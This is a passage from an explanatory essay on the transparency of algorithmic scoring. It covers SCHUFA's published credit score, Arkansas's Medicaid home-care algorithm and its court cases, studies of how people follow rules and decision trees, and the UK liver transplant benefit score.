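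A third group had trouble with their data. One man asked SCHUFA to correct its record of how long he had lived at his address. SCHUFA required an official certificate of residence, which he would have to pay for, and did not tell him where the wrong date had come from. Another wrote in early April to ask for information and a correction and had heard nothing by 3 May. Jäger lists further sources of error, such as mistaken identity and a missing note that a debt has been paid. Unlike the secret formula, the published table shows how much an error changes the score. If SCHUFA wrongly recorded that Lena had just moved, she could see from the table that the error lowered her score by 63 points and put her in a worse rating class. She would still have to check her stored data to discover the error.

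The vzbv cases also bear on SCHUFA's old argument for secrecy. People told advisers that they felt forced to plan contracts and changes of provider around their score. A large part of the score is hard to manipulate, since nobody can backdate a credit card by 15 years. But a person can easily gain points by putting off a switch to a cheaper account, though she then pays higher fees. The invented lender's applicants might space out their applications in a similar way.

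### Replies from SCHUFA and the government

SCHUFA defends individual criteria with statistics. It says that people who have lived at an address only briefly run a higher risk of payment difficulties, and that people who apply for many cards or accounts within a year default more often. Inquiries used to make up about 40% of the score for banks, and SCHUFA says it has halved this to around 20%, partly because people now compare offers online. The table matches this, as the two criteria for inquiries account for 216 of the 999 points, or 22%. According to vzbv, SCHUFA says it is also working on the problem of people who lose points by changing contracts.

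The German government has been more reserved. *Auskunfteien und ihre Folgen für Verbraucherinnen und Verbraucher* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2026) reprints its May 2026 answers to questions from the party Die Linke. The government had no findings on how many entries at credit agencies are wrong or unlawful, and referred to the data protection authorities of the federal states. Asked whether it saw shortcomings in the transparency of credit scoring, it did not answer yes or no. It pointed to existing rights to correction and deletion, under which an agency must respond within a month, and to a new provision, section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act. It regards companies' demand for scores as a sign that companies find them suitable. It is also funding a research project on a "fair open" credit scoring system. The project runs until the end of 2026 and includes a comparison with European countries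 that have publicly run scores.

Section 37a applies from 20 November 2026 and could change the table. It bars scores from using a person's age, sex or name, payments into and out of bank accounts, and address data. A company press release in Mittelstand Cafe, *Kreditscoring ab 20. November 2026*, notes that it is for regulators and courts to decide whether "address data" includes how long someone has lived at an address. If it does, the table would lose up to 94 points, and Lena could move house without losing any points. Bitkom (2026), the digital industry's association, had opposed a blanket ban on using address and account data because companies also use such data to prevent fraud.

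### Why these points, and how well they predict

The statistics that SCHUFA cites for its criteria show whether something raises or lowers the risk of payment difficulties, but not by how much. Lena can read that a recent move raises the risk, but not why twelve years at one address should be worth 63 points when a mortgage is worth 55. According to Berliner Morgenpost, SCHUFA's statisticians picked the twelve criteria as especially informative, but the explanations of the individual criteria contain no default rates that would let an outsider check this.

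The total has the same limitation. SCHUFA used to express the basic score as a percentage, and its letters to consumers in 2023 included probabilities that they would pay. It dropped the percentages for the sake of clarity and now describes scores in words, such as "acceptable" for a slightly increased probability of default. Lena can check every step of the calculation, but she does not learn what probability of default her 704 points correspond to.

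SCHUFA also does not appear to have published how accurately the new score predicts default, or how it compares with the old ones, so it is unclear whether reducing 250 criteria to twelve made the score less accurate. Rudin argues that complex models gain little on tables of meaningful data, which suggests that the loss could be small, but she did not test SCHUFA's data. The old and new formulas put 17% of people in different classes based on the same facts. If SCHUFA followed those people for two years and published how many of them defaulted, anyone could see which formula had classified them more accurately.

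SCHUFA may provide some information on accuracy for its old scores first. UA.News' *Schufa to update old credit scores under new data protection rules*, citing Der Spiegel, reports that SCHUFA will add an indicator of forecast quality to the free data copy for old scores calculated from 20 November 2026. SCHUFA will also name the data used and the most heavily weighted criteria.

### The score the lender used

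These old scores matter because many companies still use them. Jäger reports that only about a quarter of SCHUFA's business partners adopted the new score at first, that half are expected to have done so by the end of 2026, and that banks will not use it until 2028. Christine Steffen, a consumer adviser whom Jäger quotes, objects that in the meantime people cannot tell which score a company uses or how it is calculated. If a bank refuses Lena a loan in 2026, she may be in a position close to CK's, with an accurate explanation of her 704 points but a decision based on a different score.

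In September 2026, ntv's *Bericht* (2026) reported journalists' findings that SCHUFA uses "invisible" scores. Rhein-Zeitung's *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz* (2026) reports that companies can obtain additional credit data on request and that SCHUFA denies being less transparent than it claims. UA.News reports that separate scores for industries and individual clients will continue until the end of 2028 at the latest.

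Even a company that uses the new score makes its own decision, and it may also consider income, which SCHUFA has no information about. A study summarised by idw, a German science news service, found that the importance of an agency's information varies greatly between lenders. It matters less to a bank that already knows the customer than to an online shop that doesn't, and a reported default influences the decision more than the score does. SCHUFA's table doesn't include any company's threshold, so Lena can calculate that she has dropped below 709, but not whether this affects any company's decision.

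A ruling of Germany's Federal Court of Justice on 21 October 2026 makes it somewhat easier to get an explanation of a SCHUFA score. Four people had sued SCHUFA to have their old scores explained. Berliner Zeitung's *Schufa-Urteil* reports that the court gave them a right to an explanation only if a company relied decisively on the score in a decision that significantly harmed them. It overturned four judgments in their favour because the lower court had not checked this. However, the court also said that if SCHUFA sent a company a consumer's score and the company turned the consumer down at around the same time, courts will presume that the score was decisive unless there is evidence against it. SCHUFA would then owe the consumer more than it sent the four claimants in 2023, when it listed their scores, rating levels and probabilities in a table and referred them to the internet for the rest.

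## When readable rules become too many to follow

Lena can check her SCHUFA score with twelve look-ups and one addition. In January 2016, the US state of Arkansas began using a much longer set of rules to allocate home care under Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Medicaid pays for aides who help disabled and elderly people wash, eat and get out of bed. Nurses used to judge how many hours of help each person needed. Under the new system, a nurse recorded the person's answers and a computer calculated the hours.

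*What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* (Lecher, 2018) reports that Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and uses a wheelchair, had her care cut from 56 hours a week to 32 in 2016. An assessor asked her the usual questions, typed the answers into a computer and told her the new total. Her condition had not improved, and she says that neither she nor the assessor quite understood what had happened. Kevin De Liban, a lawyer at Legal Aid of Arkansas, heard similar stories from other people on the programme. He says the nurses told them, "It's not me; it's the computer."

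### From 280 questions to 23 groups

The algorithm came from InterRAI, a non-profit network of health researchers. Its president, Brant Fries of the University of Michigan, began developing such tools for nursing homes in the 1980s. *ARChoices*, Legal Aid of Arkansas' guide for people on the programme, describes how Arkansas used the algorithm. A nurse asked more than 280 questions, many scored from 0 (independent) to 6 (totally dependent). Software then sorted the person into one of 23 groups, each with a fixed number of hours a week. Lecher adds that only about 60 of the questions counted towards the hours, and that the sorting worked like a flowchart.

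The algorithm determined only how much care one group got relative to another, perhaps two or three times as much. State officials set the actual hours. According to Legal Aid of Arkansas, the state admitted in court documents that it had lost the data it used to set them. So even a patient who worked out her correct group could not have found out why that group got 32 hours instead of 40.

The algorithm fills about 20 printed pages. It consists of conditions that someone could read one at a time, unlike a neural network. But the director of the responsible division and senior members of his staff testified that they did not understand it, could not explain it and knew of nobody in the department who could.

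For some people, an answer of 3 instead of 4 on one of a handful of items meant losing dozens of hours a month. Fries did not call this wrong, and said that such systems always have people at the margin. De Liban kept a list of what he called "algorithmic absurdities". One assessor had recorded that a person had no foot problems, because the person was an amputee. De Liban also says that a patient who caught pneumonia could end up with fewer hours, which Fries denies.

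An invented flowchart of two questions shows how this could happen. The first question is whether the patient has pneumonia. If she does, she gets 30 hours. If not, the second question is whether she needs a lot of help with eating. If she does, she gets 40 hours, and otherwise 20. Each rule looks sensible by itself, since a patient with pneumonia gets more than the basic 20 hours. But a patient who needs a lot of help with eating loses ten hours when she gets pneumonia. A careful reader will notice this in a flowchart of two questions, but with 60 items and 23 groups, someone would have to run many cases through the algorithm twice, with and without pneumonia, to find out whether De Liban or Fries is right.

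### The errors that came out in court

Ethel Jacobs was 90, had advanced dementia and used a feeding tube. The new system cut her care from 46 to 35 hours a week, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas (2016), which represented her in a federal lawsuit. At the trial in October 2016, De Liban asked Fries whether he could sort a person into a category himself from their assessment. Fries said he could, given a little time, and worked through Jacobs's answers. The software had put her in a less severe group than the one she belonged in. After a break, a lawyer for the state told the court that there had been a mistake and that the state would restore her hours.

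It took a federal lawsuit to get this replication, and the man who carried it out had invented the algorithm.

The state's software vendor had installed a version of the algorithm that ignored diabetes problems. Fries later told the state that this omission had worked against about 19% of all beneficiaries. New York uses the same version, and he did not consider the choice an error, though his report called the more common version a "slightly better" match for Arkansas. The software also handled cerebral palsy incorrectly, which produced wrong results for hundreds of people, mostly by lowering their hours. The vendor's president accepted that this was his company's mistake.

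A patient who checks her own case can easily miss faults like these. If she had diabetes and recalculated her hours with the vendor's version of the algorithm, her result would have matched the vendor's. She could have discovered the omission only by comparing two versions or by wondering why her diabetes made no difference.

The appeals process did not reveal the faults either. At one point before the ruling, 196 people had appealed and nine had won, most of them Legal Aid clients who fought on procedural grounds. When officials learned about the cerebral palsy fault, some suggested in emails that people who had not appealed had given up their right to fight the cut. De Liban asked how anyone could have appealed over a software problem that the department had not found. One official eventually wrote that compensating these people felt like the right thing to do.

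In *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2016), the US District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas dismissed Jacobs's claim that the state lacked "ascertainable standards" (standards that people can find out) for allocating care. But it ruled for her on notice, requiring the state to restore her hours until it explained in writing the specific reasons for the change. The judge gave his reasons orally, so they are not in the written judgment. In a later order on legal fees, *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2017), he called ascertainability "the core of the case" and noted that he had required a substantial expansion of the notice. In effect, Arkansas could keep rules that its own officials could not explain, as long as it told each person why her hours had changed.

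The state then began sending people lists of the assessment items that had changed since the previous year. Such a list helps someone whose nurse wrote down a wrong answer, but it is much less useful to someone like Dobbs, who lost hours in 2016 because the method changed, not because her condition did. Like SCHUFA's customers in March 2026, she would have had to compare two methods, and the old one was a nurse's judgement. Dobbs got her hours back after the federal ruling, lost them again after the state revised its notices, and regained them during an appeal, around the time the cerebral palsy fault came to light.

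Another lawsuit concerned what the state had told the public before it introduced the system. Seven beneficiaries sued in state court in January 2017, alleging that the switch had cut their hours by an average of 43%, according to Justia's summary of a ruling in the case, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017). The Arkansas Department of Human Services says on its website that in May 2018 the court barred it from using the algorithm for anyone until it had properly adopted the rule. The department's public notice had not mentioned the nature and significance of the change. The department proposed an emergency rule, and a council of legislators approved it within the week, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018). In January 2019 Arkansas moved to a different assessment tool. That tool also passes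 a nurse's questions through an algorithm, according to the complaint in *Elder v. Putnam*, a later federal case.

### Experiments with the rules on the page

Arkansas's patients did not have the rules in front of them, so their confusion is weak evidence about how well people can follow long rules. Lage, Chen and colleagues tested this more directly in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019). They gave online participants invented rules about the meals and medicines of aliens, so that prior knowledge would not help. Participants had to work out an answer from the rules, check a suggested answer, or decide whether a change in the facts would alter it.

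The researchers varied how long the rules were, how often the same terms recurred and how many newly defined concepts the reader had to keep track of. New concepts affected performance more than repeated terms did, in both settings and in all three tasks. The effect was mainly on how long people took, and much less on their errors. This suggests that page count is a poor measure of how hard a rule set is to follow. Arkansas's algorithm turned answers into scores and then sorted people by those scores, so its readers would have had to keep track of some intermediate results as well as the answers.

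*Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) compared two common ways of presenting a model. With weights, the reader multiplies each attribute of a case by a factor and adds up the results. With a decision tree, she compares one attribute with a threshold, follows the matching branch, and repeats this until she reaches an answer. The researchers first listened to 24 students think aloud as they used these explanations. In a larger study, 340 people then completed 27,600 trials with weights, a tree or a mixture of the two. The cases were wines and mushrooms with six attributes each, and participants either predicted the AI's output or changed one attribute to get a different output.

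The weights helped most with the wines, whose attributes had fairly linear effects, and the tree helped most with the mushrooms, where the pattern was less linear. The researchers' example tree for the mushrooms is more complex than the one for the wines, so a longer rule is not always less helpful than a list of weights. But the two tasks differed in more than the complexity of their trees, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of length.

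Two other results from the study are more relevant to someone in Dobbs's position. Participants' predictions from the tree were significantly less accurate when they had to work from memory, but they didn't have the same trouble with the weights. They were also worse at finding a change that would alter the output than at predicting the output, because they had to reason backwards through the explanation. A patient who has lost hours is likely to ask this harder kind of question. The trees in the study approximated a neural network and were not the rules it followed, so these findings are about how people use rules, whether or not the rules are faithful.

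In *How Simple Can It Get?*, Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026) began with a readable but unwieldy model. It predicts loan defaults by multiplying together 42 items of data about a loan, each raised to its own power. They then shortened it in several ways. The *pruned* formula keeps only the items with the largest powers. A *directional* rule also drops the sizes of the powers and keeps only whether each item raises or lowers the risk. A scorecard turns each remaining item into a yes-or-no condition worth one to five points, and a tally counts the conditions equally.

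| Form of the loan rule | How well it singles out defaults | Agreement with the full formula |
|---|---|---|
| Full formula, 42 items | 0.886 | 1.000 |
| Pruned formula | 0.885 | 0.846 |
| Directional rule | 0.642 | 0.568 |
| Scorecard | 0.329 | 0.206 |
| Tally | 0.300 | 0.196 |

The middle column is the area under the precision–recall curve, which is high when a rule catches most of the defaults without flagging many good loans. A random ordering would score about 0.10. The last column compares how two rules rank pairs of loans (1 means the same order, and 0 means no relationship). Removing most of the 42 items barely reduced accuracy. Turning amounts into yes-or-no conditions reduced it a great deal, but the researchers split each item at its median, and a lender that chose its cut-offs carefully would probably do better.

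In a small example from the same paper, a scorecard gives a borrower 5 points for using much of her credit limit, 3 for short employment and 1 for low age, and flags her if she has 6 or more. The matching tally flags anyone who meets at least two of the three conditions. A young borrower with a new job who uses little of her credit meets two conditions but has only 4 points, so the tally flags her and the scorecard does not. A lender that decides by the scorecard therefore can't use the tally to explain its decisions, even if the tally is easier to read. The lender could decide by the tally instead, but its decisions would be less accurate on the loan data.

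Lumadjeng and colleagues also showed 36 people the four shorter forms for both the loan model and a fraud model with four items. Participants correctly identified how a stated condition affected the prediction in 92% to 100% of responses. All three simplified rules also seemed easier to understand than the pruned formula. Preferences for practical use depended on profession. The 14 respondents with a background in finance or risk chose the directional rule in 57% of assessments and a point-based form in 29%. The 20 AI researchers chose a point-based form in 72% and the directional rule in 18%.

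The comprehension figure is impressive, but the task was rather narrow. A person needs to understand only one line to say whether a high income raises or lowers the predicted risk. The respondents never saw the 42-item formula, and the longest rule they did see had seven conditions. So the results don't rule out that people could understand every line of a rule set and still be unable to follow the whole. The finance professionals also preferred a directional rule that a borrower could not apply to herself, because it describes interest or payments as "high" or "low" without giving an amount. The researchers describe this part of their work as exploratory, and it measured what people said they would prefer rather than how they made decisions.

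### Facts on a path that make no difference

If a rule set is too long to follow, an agency could show each person only the conditions that applied to her. In a decision tree, these are the conditions on the path from the first question to her result. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva showed in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (2022) that such a path can contain unnecessary conditions.

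Suppose a patient gets extra hours if she needs help with eating (x1) or with moving in bed (x2). A tree for "x1 or x2" might check eating first. If x1 = 1, she gets the extra hours and the tree stops. If x1 = 0, it checks moving in bed.

| Patient | Path through the tree | Extra hours | Facts that settle the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 = 1, x2 = 0 or 1 | x1 = 1 | Yes | x1 = 1 |
| x1 = 0, x2 = 1 | x1 = 0, x2 = 1 | Yes | x2 = 1 |
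| x1 = 0, x2 = 0 | x1 = 0, x2 = 0 | No | x1 = 0, x2 = 0 |

The patient in the second row would read that she gets extra hours because she can eat without help and can't move in bed without help. Both facts are true, and the computer checked both, but needing help to move in bed (x2 = 1) is enough to get the hours, whatever the value of x1. She might wrongly infer from the unnecessary fact that she would lose the hours if she also became unable to eat by herself. Asking about moving in bed first would not solve the problem, because patients who need help with eating but not with moving would then have a redundant condition on their path.

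A path can contain any number of redundant conditions. Suppose any one of 60 conditions is enough for extra hours, and the tree tests them in order. A patient who meets only the last one has a path of 60 facts, 59 of which make no difference. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva also found that redundant conditions were common in trees that learning programs had produced and in trees that others had published.

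A computer can remove unnecessary conditions quickly. It goes through the conditions on a path one at a time and drops each one if no path to a different answer is compatible with the conditions that remain. In the second row, we can drop x1 = 0 because the only path to "no" requires x2 = 0, which contradicts x2 = 1. We can't drop x2 = 1 as well, since both answers would then be possible. Once the program has checked every condition, those left guarantee the result, and none of them can be dropped.

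Even then, the patient may not learn everything she wants to know. If she needs help with both eating and moving, her path has one condition, x1 = 1 (she needs help with eating), and no program can shorten it. The path doesn't show that her difficulty with moving would be enough by itself to give her the same hours. If she later learned to eat without help, she might expect to lose hours that she would keep.

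### Readable in principle, opaque in practice

One defense of long rule sets is that nobody needs to know all of them. A patient needs only her own path, which can be short even in a large system. A well-balanced tree of yes-or-no questions can sort people into 23 groups in five steps and into 1,024 groups in ten, though a step may be slow if it depends on a score calculated from several answers. People deal with tax law in much the same way, by filling in the lines that apply to them. Fries managed to classify Jacobs during a court session. On this view, Arkansas went wrong because it did not publish its rules or send people their paths, and the length of the algorithm mattered little.

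The opposing view is that a rule set too large to grasp is opaque in practice, even if an expert could work through it given time. De Liban asks how anyone can know that a system works properly if the state using it doesn't understand it. Richard Eppink, legal director of the civil liberties group ACLU of Idaho, reached a similar conclusion from a case in his state. Around 2011, Idaho introduced a formula that cut some disabled people's care budgets by as much as 42%, and the state at first withheld it as a trade secret. People could appeal, but according to Eppink, the officials who heard the appeals couldn't understand the formula either and said that questioning its result was beyond their authority and expertise. He argues that a system that nobody can make understandable to the people it affects is not doing its job, even if its formula is ideal.

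Fries disagrees with Eppink. He accepts that most people can't easily understand his algorithm, but he does not see this as a problem. "My washing machine isn't simple," he told Lecher. He argues that studies support the method and that a more detailed classification serves the public better, so at some point people have to trust the experts. He also told Arkansas to phase the system in and to leave people some room to adjust its results, but he says officials ignored this advice.

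I don't think the washing machine is a good comparison, because its owner can see whether the clothes are clean. Dobbs could see that 32 hours were too few for her, but she couldn't see whether the rules gave that many to someone in her condition. Trusting Fries would not have helped a patient either, because the version of his algorithm in use was the wrong one.

For a single decision, the defence of long rule sets seems fairly strong if the agency publishes the rules, gives each person the facts that determined their result, and lets someone independent recalculate it. Few people would recalculate their own result, but a lawyer or adviser could do it for them. Arkansas met none of these conditions in early 2016.

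The defence is much weaker when the system itself needs explaining. A reader who follows one path after another may never notice that diabetes is missing, or that some patients lose hours when they fall ill. She also can't tell from the paths who has gained and who has lost. In May 2016 the state reviewed its cases and found that 47% of beneficiaries, about 4,000 people, had lost hours, but it produced no data on the size of the cuts or who had suffered most. Legal Aid suspected, based on its own clients, that the most severely disabled people had lost the most. To test this, someone would have had to run a population simulation, or at least compare everyone's hours before and after the switch.

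Nebraska introduced an InterRAI assessment for people with disabilities in 2025, though not necessarily with the same algorithm as Arkansas. Flatwater Free Press' *Benefits slashed* reports that nearly 600 people had their funding level cut, while the state says 717 more people have gained access to services. By the end of January 2026, 238 families had appealed, and the state had not reversed any decisions. Nicholas Bessey, who has disabilities, has sued for an objective assessment process, according to National Health Law Program's *Nebraskan with Disabilities, Backed by Four Nonprofits, Sues State*, a press release from his side of the case.

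*Nebraska HHS hires consultant to review disability assessment tool* (Dunker, 2026) reports that the state hired a consulting firm in August 2026 to review the tool. Lehn Straub is one of the people who appealed. His 45-year-old son, Doug, can't speak or move about by himself, and dropped from the "high" tier of need to the "intermediate" one after 20 years. The consultants may well find faults that no family could have found from its own papers, but a review of the whole tool would not necessarily tell Straub which of Doug's answers made the difference.

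## The UK liver allocation score: published, tested and simulated

Before the UK's transplant service began using a new score to offer donated livers in March 2018, its statisticians ran the score on the records of real patients and compared the results with what had happened to them. Arkansas, by contrast, counted the people who had lost hours of care only after its algorithm was in use. The UK service has also published the factors in the score and much of the mathematics. Even so, people with cancer rarely received livers under the score in its first years, and patient groups object that it still underestimates how much younger people benefit from a transplant.

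### Two predictions and a subtraction

The Transplant Benefit Score estimates how much extra life, out of the next five years, a patient would gain from a particular liver. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, a methods paper from November 2021, defines it as the difference between two estimates:

Transplant Benefit Score = M2 − M1

M1 is the patient's expected survival over five years if she stays on the waiting list. M2 is her expected survival over the five years after a transplant with the liver on offer. If she is expected to live 2.0 of the next five years without a transplant and 4.3 with one, her score is M2 minus M1, or 2.3 years. M2 depends on the donor, so a patient has a different score for every liver. A computer ranks suitable patients across the country by score, and the person at the top gets the first offer.

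The first version of the score used 21 factors about the patient and 7 about the donor. The current version uses 16 patient factors and 6 donor factors, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the policy in force since October 2025. These factors include the patient's age, type of liver disease and blood tests, and the donor's age and cause of death. Other rules apply alongside the score. The most urgent patients come first, and a candidate must have a suitable blood group and weigh within 20 kg of the donor. The computer also randomly assigns about one donor in ten to a separate list of people with less common conditions, ranked by waiting time. Livers from donors whose hearts had stopped go to hospitals, which choose the patient.

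The subtraction is easy to follow, unlike the two estimates. The statisticians fitted these to past cases with Cox regression, which starts from a survival curve for an average patient and multiplies the risk of death up or down for each factor. They fitted separate models for patients with and without cancer, making four in all. The 2021 paper lists the multipliers, so in one sense anyone can read the rules. But in the original model for cancer patients on the waiting list, the multiplier for bilirubin, a substance that builds up in the blood when the liver fails, is about 32,640.

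NHS Blood and Transplant warns readers not to interpret this number on its own, because a second line reduces the effect by 7% for every unit of sodium in the blood. At a typical sodium level of 139, the two lines nearly cancel out, and the risk goes up by a factor of about 1.4 each time bilirubin rises 2.7-fold. Lipton's flu formula had a similar weakness. The 7% is also rounded. If the exact figure were 7.5%, the factor would be about 0.6, and a failing liver would appear to protect the patient, so anyone who wanted to replicate the score would need more exact numbers than these. The labels for bilirubin and creatinine, another blood measurement, also seem to be swapped in the table for the version that a working group recommended in 2021.

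### Simulated transplants for real patients

*Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (Allen, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) describes the population simulation that led to the choice of this score. Using registrations that had not been used to build the models, the researchers worked out who would have received each liver under three rules: M1 alone, which puts the patients with the greatest need first; M2 alone; and the difference between them. They compared each result with the transplants on record, counting deaths on the waiting list and patients' total years of life, and judged the difference to be the best rule.

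The simulation was partly a validation, because the registrations hadn't been used to build the models. It also estimated how many people would die if hospitals used the models to share out too few livers. We couldn't learn that from validation alone, even if the models predicted every patient's survival accurately.

The transplant service ran 14 more simulations when it wanted to update the score. NHS Blood and Transplant's companion to the methods paper, also titled *National Liver Offering Scheme*, gives the results. The simulations cover 559 donors and 1,194 registrations from April 2018 to March 2019, the scheme's first full financial year. The table shows three of them.

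| | Died or became too ill for a transplant | Livers with a cancer patient first in line | Patient-years of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| What really happened | 61 | 66 (transplants) | – |
| Existing score | 49 | 26 | 4,086 |
| Existing score, different reference year for cancer | 50 | 104 | 3,778 |
| Recommended new version | 48 | 82 | 3,886 |

Simulating the existing score is a useful check on the method because that score was in force during the year. In the simulation, 49 people died or became too ill, while in reality 61 did. The simulated score put a cancer patient first for only 26 livers, but 66 cancer patients received one. These gaps probably arise partly because real hospitals and patients turn offers down. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, a monitoring report from October 2025, counts between 1 and 18 offers to named patients per donor,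 with a median of two. The simulation also assumed a single national waiting list and left out livers from donors whose hearts had stopped. It may still be a good way to compare two rules, but the difference between 49 and 48 people is very small beside an error of 12.

Allen and colleagues report that mortality on the waiting list fell significantly in the first two years after the scheme began in 2018, and that survival after transplants did not worsen. The longer record is less impressive. Before the scheme, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, depending on the year. NHS Blood and Transplant puts the range since then at 6% to 12%. Within two years of joining, the range was 12% to 14% before the scheme and has been 9% to 14% since. One-year survival after a transplant has not changed significantly.

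These figures can't isolate the effect of the score. They cover the pandemic, when the service stopped offering livers to named patients for over three months. The scheme also replaced regional allocation with national. In their essay *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues suspect this change may account for some of the lives saved, because very sick patients in regions short of livers could now get one from elsewhere.

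### Why cancer patients rarely came first

About 21% of the people on the simulated waiting list had hepatocellular carcinoma, a type of liver cancer, but the existing score ranked one of them first for only 5% of livers. *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and Harrison, 2023) made the problem public in a medical journal. Narayanan and colleagues explain that the model of survival on the waiting list predicted longer survival for patients with cancer than for otherwise identical patients without it.

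Raj and other defenders of the score replied in *The Lancet*. A reader's comment below Narayanan and colleagues' essay relays their argument that young people with cancer have more stable livers and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. They also pointed out that the score had reduced deaths on the waiting list. The claim about stable livers has some support. In the data behind the original model, the median bilirubin level was 21 for cancer patients and 57 for the others, so many cancer patients could probably wait safely. But this only explains why cancer patients might rank low as a group, whereas Attia and colleagues objected that the same person would rank lower with a tumour than without one.

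The year in which a patient joined the list seems to have contributed a lot to this. The original models had a multiplier for each year up to 2012, so the statisticians had to assign later patients to one of those years. They chose the earliest year in each dataset, 2006 for patients without cancer and 2009 for those with it. In the published tables, 2006 has the highest risk for patients without cancer. For cancer patients, the risk in 2009 was about half that in 2010 and two fifths of that in 2011, though 2012 was lower still and all these figures are uncertain. So the choice made new patients without cancer look sicker and probably made those with cancer look healthier. When the statisticians changed the year for cancer patients alone, from 2009 to 2011, the number of livers for which a cancer patient ranked first rose from 26 to 104.

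Narayanan and colleagues argue that the regression coefficients could not reveal the fault because patients with and without cancer have separate models. They say that detecting it required simulating a patient population. A population simulation broken down by disease would have worked, but so would a what-if simulation of a single patient. A doctor could have entered a patient's data twice, once with a small tumour and once without, and compared the expected survival. The tables also contained a clue for a statistician who knew which year new patients went into.

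The transplant service replaced the estimates on 4 October 2022. The new estimates use data up to 2016 and place new patients in the latest group of years. The working group had also recommended keeping only statistically significant factors. Almost all patients have had a transplant, died or left the list within two years, so there was very little data for the later part of the survival curve for waiting patients. The group therefore built new curves from published studies and other registries.

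The same gap limits validation. Nobody can observe how long a patient who had a transplant after three months would have lived without it, just as our invented lender cannot observe whether the people it refused would have repaid. The problem is worse for livers because doctors used to give transplants to the sickest patients first. Dropping those patients from the data when they had their transplants would have made waiting look safer than it was, so the statisticians gave extra weight to similar patients who were still waiting. This correction is sensible, but it relies on the similarities recorded in the data.

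Correcting the cancer predictions also required the group to use the simulation results to judge what share of livers was fair for cancer patients. The group ruled out simulations in which cancer patients came first for less than 10% of livers. It also ruled out two in which they came first for 23% and 24%, because those shares seemed too high for people who made up 21% of the list. In the recommended version, the share was 15%. The group estimated that this version produced 200 fewer patient-years than the existing score, a loss of about 5%, but considered fairer access for cancer patients worth that loss. In April 2025, patient groups were still asking whether the change had worked.

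### Five years or a lifetime

The dispute about age is about the five-year limit in the formula. Take two invented patients who are competing for the same liver.

| | 30-year-old woman | 65-year-old man |
|---|---|---|
| Expected survival over five years, without a transplant | 4.0 years | 2.0 years |
| Expected survival over five years, with a transplant | 4.8 years | 4.3 years |
| Gain over five years | 0.8 years | 2.3 years |
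| Gain over a lifetime | 30 years | 9.5 years |

The score ranks the man first because 2.3 is more than 0.8, although over a lifetime the woman would gain 30 years and he would gain 9.5. Her score can't exceed 1.0, however good the liver is, because she can expect to live for four of the five years without a transplant. If her prospects after a transplant stayed the same, her expected survival without one would have to fall below 2.5 years for her to rank above him.

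A patient group warned officials of this in 2015, three years before the scheme began, saying that "capping survival at five years in effect diminishes the benefits for younger patients". Narayanan and colleagues, who quote the warning, report that the developers chose five years because data were readily available for that period but not for longer follow-up.

The effect in practice seems to be large. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint response by seven patient organisations, quotes a 2024 study by several of the researchers who had criticised the cancer predictions. They found that older patients, even ones not ill enough to join the list, had a higher predicted benefit than many younger patients with very urgent disease. They compared people aged 60 or over with people aged 25 to 49 whose livers were equally diseased on standard measures. The median score was 1,317 days for the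 older group and 706 for the younger. Both groups had about the same predicted survival with a transplant, so almost all of the difference came from predicted survival on the waiting list, which was 263 days for the older patients and 861 for the younger ones.

The transplant service disputes some of the claims about age. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the *Financial Times* that no patient under 45 could score high enough for priority, "no matter how ill". In a statement that Narayanan and colleagues added to their essay, a spokesperson replied that 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score in three years, and another 285 by other routes. Trivedi's claim is therefore too strong. But the critics were asking how many younger people would have received livers without the five-year limit, and a count of those who did receive them doesn't show that.

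Narayanan and colleagues also wonder whether the developers recognised how severe the effect was. The 2021 working group had seen at least some of it. In the real year, people aged 60 or over made up 33% of the list and received 38% of the livers. In the recommended simulation they received 45%, while the share going to people under 50 fell from 29% to 24%. The group noted that fewer livers would go to younger patients and accepted this as a result of giving more priority to cancer patients, who tend to be older. The five-year limit probably also contributed, but the group did not mention it there.

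The simulation may also have hidden the harm done by the five-year limit. Its total of 3,886 patient-years for 1,194 patients is about 3.3 years each, which suggests that it too counted survival over only five years. If so, giving the liver to the man in the table would have raised the simulated total by 1.5 years, although it lowers the lifetime total by 20.5. A simulation that measures success with the same limit as the rule cannot show that the limit is a mistake, but it can still show who gains and who loses if someone breaks the results down by age.

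Validation would not have answered the complaint, which stands even if the model is right that the woman will probably survive four of the next five years without a transplant. A what-if simulation is more useful. Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old patient whose case the *Financial Times* reported, asked the health service how the score worked, and people there repeatedly told her that she wouldn't understand. She then learned how much her age counted against her from a web app that calculates the score, built by the surgeon and data scientist Ewen Harrison and his team. The patient group in 2015 had needed only a plain description of what the score would measure, without any of the multipliers, to understand the problem.

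A reasonable argument for the limit is that the woman can probably wait for another liver, while the man may not live long enough to get another, so the score gives him this one. The lifetime figures in the table don't reflect this because they compare having this liver with never having one. The argument is weaker if she keeps missing out, or if waiting itself does serious harm. One patient quoted by PSC Support was too ill to work by the second year of waiting ("I wasn't living; I was existing") and received a transplant at 39, after more than three years.

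### A fault that one line gave away

Another problem was visible in the tables. In the model that the working group recommended in November 2021, hospital inpatients without cancer have only 0.55 times the risk of dying on the waiting list that otherwise similar outpatients have. In the previous model the figure was 0.98, so being in hospital made almost no difference. The group's policy was to keep any statistically significant result, and this one was significant.

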